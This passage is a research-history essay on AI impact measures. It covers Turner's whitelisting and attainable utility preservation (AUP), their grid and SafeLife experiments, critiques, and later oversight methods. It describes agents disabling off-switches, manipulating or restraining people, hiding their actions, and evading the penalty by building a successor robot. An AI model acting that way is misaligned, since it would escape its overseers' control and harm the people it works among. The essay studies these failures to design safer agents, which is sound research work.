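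Turner's condition about the full plan solves this case, since M is penalized for the vase only if it leaves the door open. But the same condition allows M to cancel delayed effects that people want. Suppose M earns its reward for opening a sluice, and the whitelist does not include the crops that will grow as a result. M can lower its penalty by closing the sluice before anything grows.

This complicates another trade-off that the same commenter proposed, between avoiding offsetting and avoiding manipulation. The commenter thought the step-wise comparison would probably prevent offsetting but encourage manipulation, and that the inaction baseline would do the reverse. The experiments support the prediction about offsetting. In the conveyor-belt test, every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues combined with a step-wise baseline left the rescued vase off the belt. A 2025 paper, *Autonomous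 Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, still uses the step-wise baseline, partly because it avoids penalizing the same action several times.

However, some offsetting is good. Closing the door undoes part of what the agent did, and people would want the agent to close it. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) suggest keeping the inaction baseline that starts from the beginning and rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done. An agent that put a rescued vase back on the belt would lose reward, while one that closed the door would not. This could make the baseline more attractive, but the agent would still be penalized for people's reactions, so it would gain nothing by getting people to do its damage but could gain by manipulating them into doing nothing.

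The commenter also doubted that penalizing M for human reactions would lead to stasis, because freezing people is itself a very large effect. The penalty might instead lead M to avoid undue influence. Turner replied that he did not know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without creating a strong incentive for offsetting.

Turner considered dropping the whitelist and penalizing any difference between the changes that happen at each step and those that would have happened if M had done nothing. This might prevent both stasis and manipulation, but it would tie the world to a single course of events. The commenter pointed out that it would also bring back offsetting. If M deflects an asteroid that would have killed everyone, everything people do afterwards departs from the baseline, in which they died, so M has an incentive to stop them.

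In a later discussion, a commenter defended a compromise in which M would predict how people will react to an action and be penalized for those reactions once, when it acts. The reactions would then become part of the baseline, so M would have no further reason to prevent them. M would also be penalized for damage that it expected other people to do because of its action. Turner thought this was generally a good property, but he worried that M would restrict people's possible reactions before acting. The incentive for clinginess would therefore remain, but it would apply before M acts.

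### Information and shared responsibility

Turner still thought a better rule might exist, and he guessed it would use either information asymmetry or something like the Shapley value. With information asymmetry, H and M would know different things at each step of the imagined comparison, though he did not work out how. The Shapley value divides a joint result among the participants according to what each one adds, averaged over every order in which they could join.

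In the vase example, neither M's push nor H alone breaks anything, but together they break one vase, so each is responsible for half. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) uses this method to divide up the part of an action's effect that passes through other agents. *Agents that Matter* (2026) compares this method with a simpler one that changes one agent's behavior while leaving the others unchanged. Under the simpler method, M and H would each be responsible for the whole breakage, since the vase would not have broken without both of them.

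Dividing responsibility this way does not solve Turner's problem. If M threatens H into breaking the vase, the Shapley value assigns each of them half the responsibility. M's penalty would be smaller than if it broke the vase itself, and M would still gain by restraining anyone who might break one in response to its actions.

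## Attainable utility: from effects on the world to the ability to achieve goals

Turner saw the trade-off between clinginess and scapegoating as strong evidence that no simple idea lies behind the word "impact", and he worried that his own writing had left him with no work to do. On 2 September 2018 he published "Impact Measure Desiderata", a list of properties that a measure would need before anyone could trust it with a very capable agent. Several of them rule out whitelisting. The measure should not depend on human values, because a measure built on the values an AI has learned could fail at the same time as the AI's goal. It should give roughly the same result however the agent divides up the world, so it can't rest on one ontology. It should create no incentive for offsetting. It should also avoid both clinginess and scapegoating, though two months earlier he had suspected that this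 would require difficult value judgments.

Sixteen days later, in "Towards a New Impact Measure", Turner wrote that he had found a simple core after all, and that the trouble came from thinking about "effects on the world". A measure based on effects needs a way to decide who is responsible for them, and each way he had tried led to one fault or the other. He instead began by asking why an event matters to anyone. People call an impact bad when it leaves them less able to achieve their goals, so impact in general, good or bad, is a change in the ability to achieve goals. Calculating what people can achieve would be complicated, so Turner used the agent's own abilities as a stand-in for theirs. He called the resulting measure attainable utility preservation, or AUP.

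### The penalty

An agent's attainable utility for a goal is how well it could achieve that goal from its present position if it tried. Turner compares the money a person has with the money they could still make within a year by acting as well as possible. In simple form, the penalty is:

penalty(action) = the sum, over a set of goals u, of w(u) × |attainable u after acting − attainable u after doing nothing|

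Here w(u) is the weight on goal u. In Turner's idealized version, the set contains every utility function that a computer program could calculate, and simpler ones get more weight. No real agent could evaluate them all, so in practice designers supply a small set.

The penalty applies to gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to achieve goals, because Turner wanted to discourage both. An agent that uses a factory's steel for paperclips loses the ability to make other things from it, while an agent that seizes the factory becomes better at almost everything. To set the scale, the agent estimates the penalty for a trivial action, such as making one paperclip, and designers allow it a budget of N impacts of that size. The agent divides each penalty by the budget before subtracting it from its utility.

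In Turner's smallest example, an agent stands near a bucket of red paint and a closet with a one-way door. Its task is to paint the floor, which it can do by knocking over the bucket. The penalty uses four goals, each with a weight of 1/4: the floor is painted, the floor is unpainted, the agent is in the closet, and the agent is outside it. The budget is 0.5.

| Action | Goals the agent can no longer achieve | Penalty | Penalty ÷ budget | Task utility | Net utility |
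|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paint | Floor unpainted | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Enter the closet | Floor painted; agent outside | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The agent therefore paints the floor and then does nothing. Entering the closet doesn't change any object into another kind, so a whitelist would have allowed it. AUP penalizes it because the agent, once inside, can't reach the paint or leave. AUP also penalizes two harms that whitelisting missed, the wiped hard drive and the box stuck in a corner, as long as some goal in the set depends on the data or the box's position.

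The penalty on gains matters most for off-switches. Suppose an agent has three goals in its set, could achieve any of them if left running, and is 95% sure that someone will try to shut it down. It can achieve nothing once it is off, so disabling the switch raises all three attainable utilities from 0 to 1 in 95% of cases. The penalty is 0.95, or 1.9 after dividing by a budget of 0.5. Utility in Turner's scheme never exceeds 1, so the agent always does better by leaving the switch alone.

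### What carried over from June

Turner kept the step-by-step comparison but dropped the objects, the whitelist and every attempt to decide which agent caused what. Suppose the plan is to open a door, cross the room and sit down. The agent scores the crossing by comparing what happens if it opens the door, crosses and then waits with what happens if it opens the door and then waits. Turner had used the same form of comparison for the vase.

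AUP also changes how other people behave in the imagined histories. In the June post, people reacted to the same actions by the agent in both histories, so their reactions canceled out. Under AUP, they react in each history to what the agent does in that history.

AUP also dropped the condition about the full plan. In June, an agent could push a vase off a table without penalty if it planned to catch it. Under AUP the push incurs a penalty, because the penalty is calculated as if the agent stopped acting right afterwards. This protects the vase if someone switches the agent off midway, but it makes some harmless plans awkward. In one of Turner's grids, a dog walks across the agent's route. The agent waits until near the end of its plan to step into the dog's path, because only then does the calculation include no period of inaction in which the agent could hit the dog.

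AUP also rules out one kind of offsetting. Each step adds an absolute value to the total penalty, so no later action can reduce it, and an agent that has rescued a vase gains nothing by returning it to the belt. But adding absolute values penalizes repairs too. In the earlier example of the door that lets in the wind, opening the door incurs a penalty because it makes "the vase is intact" unattainable if the agent then waits. Closing the door makes the goal attainable again, which also incurs a penalty, so an AUP agent has less reason to close it than an agent with no penalty.

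### Tests on small grids

Turner tried AUP in seven grid worlds, including two based on the earlier experiments. Sushi tests for clinginess, and Conveyor Belt tests for offsetting. Agents that planned ahead with access to the simulator behaved well in both. Agents that learned by trial and error could not compare the results of waiting for more than one step, so they had trouble with the dog and with an off-switch that takes effect after two turns.

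Turner also estimated, without running it, how whitelisting would do on this set. With no configuration, it would pass only the grid in which the agent must not break a vase. With a properly filled list, which requires knowing in advance which changes matter, it would pass five of the seven, failing on the box in the corner and the off-switch.

In December 2018 Turner followed the post with a paper in which clinginess seemed to return. An agent that learned by trial and error showed it in Sushi when the budget was set to 90. Turner suspected that the cause was the way the agent had learned during training, because agents that planned with the same learned values and budget behaved well. Further work confirmed this, and he replaced the paper with a corrected version. Mowshowitz and Slepnev awarded the paper one of two first prizes of $7,500 in the fourth and last round of the AI Alignment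 Prize. The other went to Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, whose comment on clinginess had prompted Turner's second post.

A revised account by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, shows which parts of the design do the work. They changed one choice at a time and ran each version in five grids. They also tested relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues had proposed, which penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would be from the baseline. It amounts to a special case of AUP in which each goal is to reach one particular state and only losses count. Three of the grids bear on the earlier problems:

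| Agent | Leaves the rescued vase off the belt | Lets a pallet reach a person | Leaves its off-switch alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Yes | Yes | No |
| AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Yes | No | No |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, counting losses only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | No | Yes | No |

The baseline determines the results in the first two columns, and only the step-by-step baseline of the three avoids both faults. Turner already had a step-by-step comparison in June, so these two successes are poor evidence for the new definition of impact. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five grids if it used the same baseline and counted gains as well as losses.

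The better evidence for the new definition is that the goals in the set could be random. Each random goal assigned an arbitrary reward to every state of the grid, and five of them were enough to keep the agent from pushing the box into the corner. If goals were unrelated, an agent would need an enormous number before one happened to resemble "don't trap the box". An action that ruins one goal seems to tend to affect many others, so a few arbitrary goals can protect something nobody specified.

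### Does AUP escape the trade-off?

Turner wrote that AUP clearly has no incentive for scapegoating, because it never assigns blame. In the earlier example, the agent threatens to hurt someone unless they break a vase. AUP compares a history in which the person hears the threat with one in which they don't. The vase breaks only in the first, so AUP penalizes the agent as soon as it makes the threat, provided the vase matters to some goal in the set.

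AUP penalizes the agent for people's reactions only once, when it acts, as in the compromise described earlier. Any later interference, such as locking people up, would bring a new penalty because it changes what the agent could achieve. This improves on whitelisting, which might not penalize stasis.

The agent can still gain by limiting people's reactions before it acts, as Turner feared, provided that doing so has little impact in itself. Hiding what it is doing may be the way with the least impact. Turner listed clinginess and concealment among the tactics that could defeat his penalty, and he proposed a further rule, intent verification, which would impose a prohibitive penalty on any action that does not make the agent's main goal more attainable than doing nothing would. Stopping bystanders from reacting does not help the agent paint a floor, so the rule would forbid it.

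But restraining people often helps with a task. An agent that locks the room while the paint dries makes the floor more likely to stay painted, but also prevents whatever people would have done in there. Intent verification would allow this. Turner had no proof that the rule worked, and the grids could not provide evidence either way, because the trade-off concerned people who respond to the agent, and the people in the grids wait for sushi or a pallet without responding to it.

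The researcher Stuart Armstrong later found that an AUP agent could get around its penalty by building another agent to act for it. In his example, a robot earns reward when a button is pressed at the far end of a long corridor. Glowing squares along the way would give it the power to teleport, but the penalty keeps it from approaching them. The robot instead builds a second robot, which walks to a glowing square, teleports to the button and presses it. The penalty measures only what the first robot could achieve, and building the second one doesn't change that. The first robot does nothing while the second acts, so it incurs no further penalty.

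Turner had expected AUP to penalize creating a powerful successor about as heavily as becoming one. In 2020 he tried to close such loopholes by making the agent's main goal the only goal in the set. Armstrong replied that an agent able to restrict its own future actions could still defeat the measure, and Turner basically agreed. The successor loophole resembles scapegoating, with a machine in place of the coerced human. AUP does remove the incentive to threaten people in the cases Turner had worried about and the incentive to restrain them afterward, but his claim to have escaped the trade-off was too strong.

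### A larger test

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a set of game levels with billions of possible states. Patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules, and an agent can disturb them just by walking past. The agent earned reward for building or removing certain patterns, and a hidden score measured damage to green ones. The penalty used a single goal that nobody had designed. A neural network learned from random exploration to compress the agent's view into one number, and the goal was to make that number high.

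Across four kinds of level, AUP agents caused about 28%, 39%, 63% and 75% as many side effects as agents trained by the same method without a penalty. They earned more reward than the unpenalized agents in two kinds of level, about the same in one and less in the other. A cruder penalty, on any difference from the starting state, often prevented more damage where the surroundings were static. But in levels where new cells kept appearing at random, agents with that penalty wandered and usually earned no reward.

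Some of these results remain unexplained. In the small grids, adding goals to the set had reduced side effects, but in SafeLife the agent did worse with four or eight goals than with one. When the researchers raised the weight on the penalty far enough, the agent stopped moving. The results show that AUP can limit damage without a list of what to protect, but not whether it avoids clinginess or scapegoating, since the levels contain no people.

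### Later judgments

In 2019 Turner argued against the premise of his June 2018 posts. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, he asked readers to find events that matter a great deal although no object changes its identity, or events that matter little although objects do. His own answers include losing one's keys and failing an important exam. Scrambling stars that nobody can ever reach would change the world vastly but matter to no one.

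A commenter objected that an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values to tell what matters to people, and that once we could give it that understanding, the theory might add little safety. Another participant answered that a slightly wrong set of goals in a penalty should do far less harm than a slightly wrong main goal. Turner said that the theory explained why people find things impactful and that he had yet to discuss what to build. It is fair to separate those questions, but AUP as built relies on the agent's abilities rising and falling with ours, and in Armstrong's robot example they don't.

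Oliver Habryka recommended a grant for Turner but wrote that impact measures were very unlikely to bring much progress on the core problems of alignment. In April 2019 Turner asked on LessWrong for the *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. Krakovna's main concern was that a measure with no information about human values would mostly respond to things like the positions of air molecules. The same objection had been made to measuring total particle displacement, and it is not clear that random goals avoid it outside gridworlds. She thought a broad sample of things people care about might be enough, and much easier to supply than a full account of human values. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, she said it was not that important for a measure to be free of values.

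Wei Dai, another contributor to the discussion, thought AUP aimed only to prevent catastrophes, and that an AI made safe only by AUP therefore could not safely do ordinary jobs such as inventing a better widget. The researcher Rohin Shah expected that making an AI safe without human values would make it much less useful. Later results in SafeLife partly addressed Shah's concern, since agents there stayed useful, though they only had to avoid modest damage in a game.

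Paul Christiano's doubt would apply even to a perfect measure. He expected things to go wrong gradually, as AI makes the world change faster than people can follow, and he asked in what sense the terrible outcomes involve more impact than the intended ones. Turner's own list of reasons included a similar worry, along with the risk that one careless developer sets the budget too high or discards the measure. By 2020 he was "not that excited" about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI, and he valued the research more for clarifying why agents seek power. The AUP work became part of his 2022 dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*.

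Turner has since withdrawn the September list as a way of grading impact measures. His website now carries a warning above the AUP post and several later ones that they treat reward functions as specifying goals, which he considers a serious misconception. He writes that reward shapes what a system becomes during training, and that the system need not end up pursuing it. The arithmetic in his examples still holds for an agent that chooses plans by their penalized utility. But if designers train a neural network with the AUP penalty subtracted from its reward, they can't assume that the trained system will try to keep its impact low.

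### Recent uses of the idea

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) avoids that assumption by applying a penalty modeled on AUP when the agent acts, regardless of how it was trained. The penalty replaces attainable utilities with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller language models or simple safety checks. For each action the agent proposes, the method adds up how far each overseer's score for the action differs from the same overseer's score for a cautious default, such as doing nothing. A controller raises the penalty's weight after a bad outcome and lowers it after safe ones, which keeps the rate of bad outcomes near a target the user chooses. In a modified version of SWE-bench, a test of real programming problems, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that was working against them. In a set of text-based games, the method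 substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving reward.

This fixes a practical weakness of AUP, which gave designers no principled way to choose the weight. It also loses what Turner had wanted most in September 2018. The overseers can use human judgments about what is safe, and the controller can respond only to bad outcomes that someone has defined and can detect.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses an extension of AUP as one of several safeguards, alongside separate terms for deferring to people, preserving access to the off-switch and telling the truth. All of these safeguards take strict priority over the task. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) departs further from Turner by giving a limit on harm to the people affected priority over the agent's own objective. It contrasts this with AUP, which protects the agent's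 own options.
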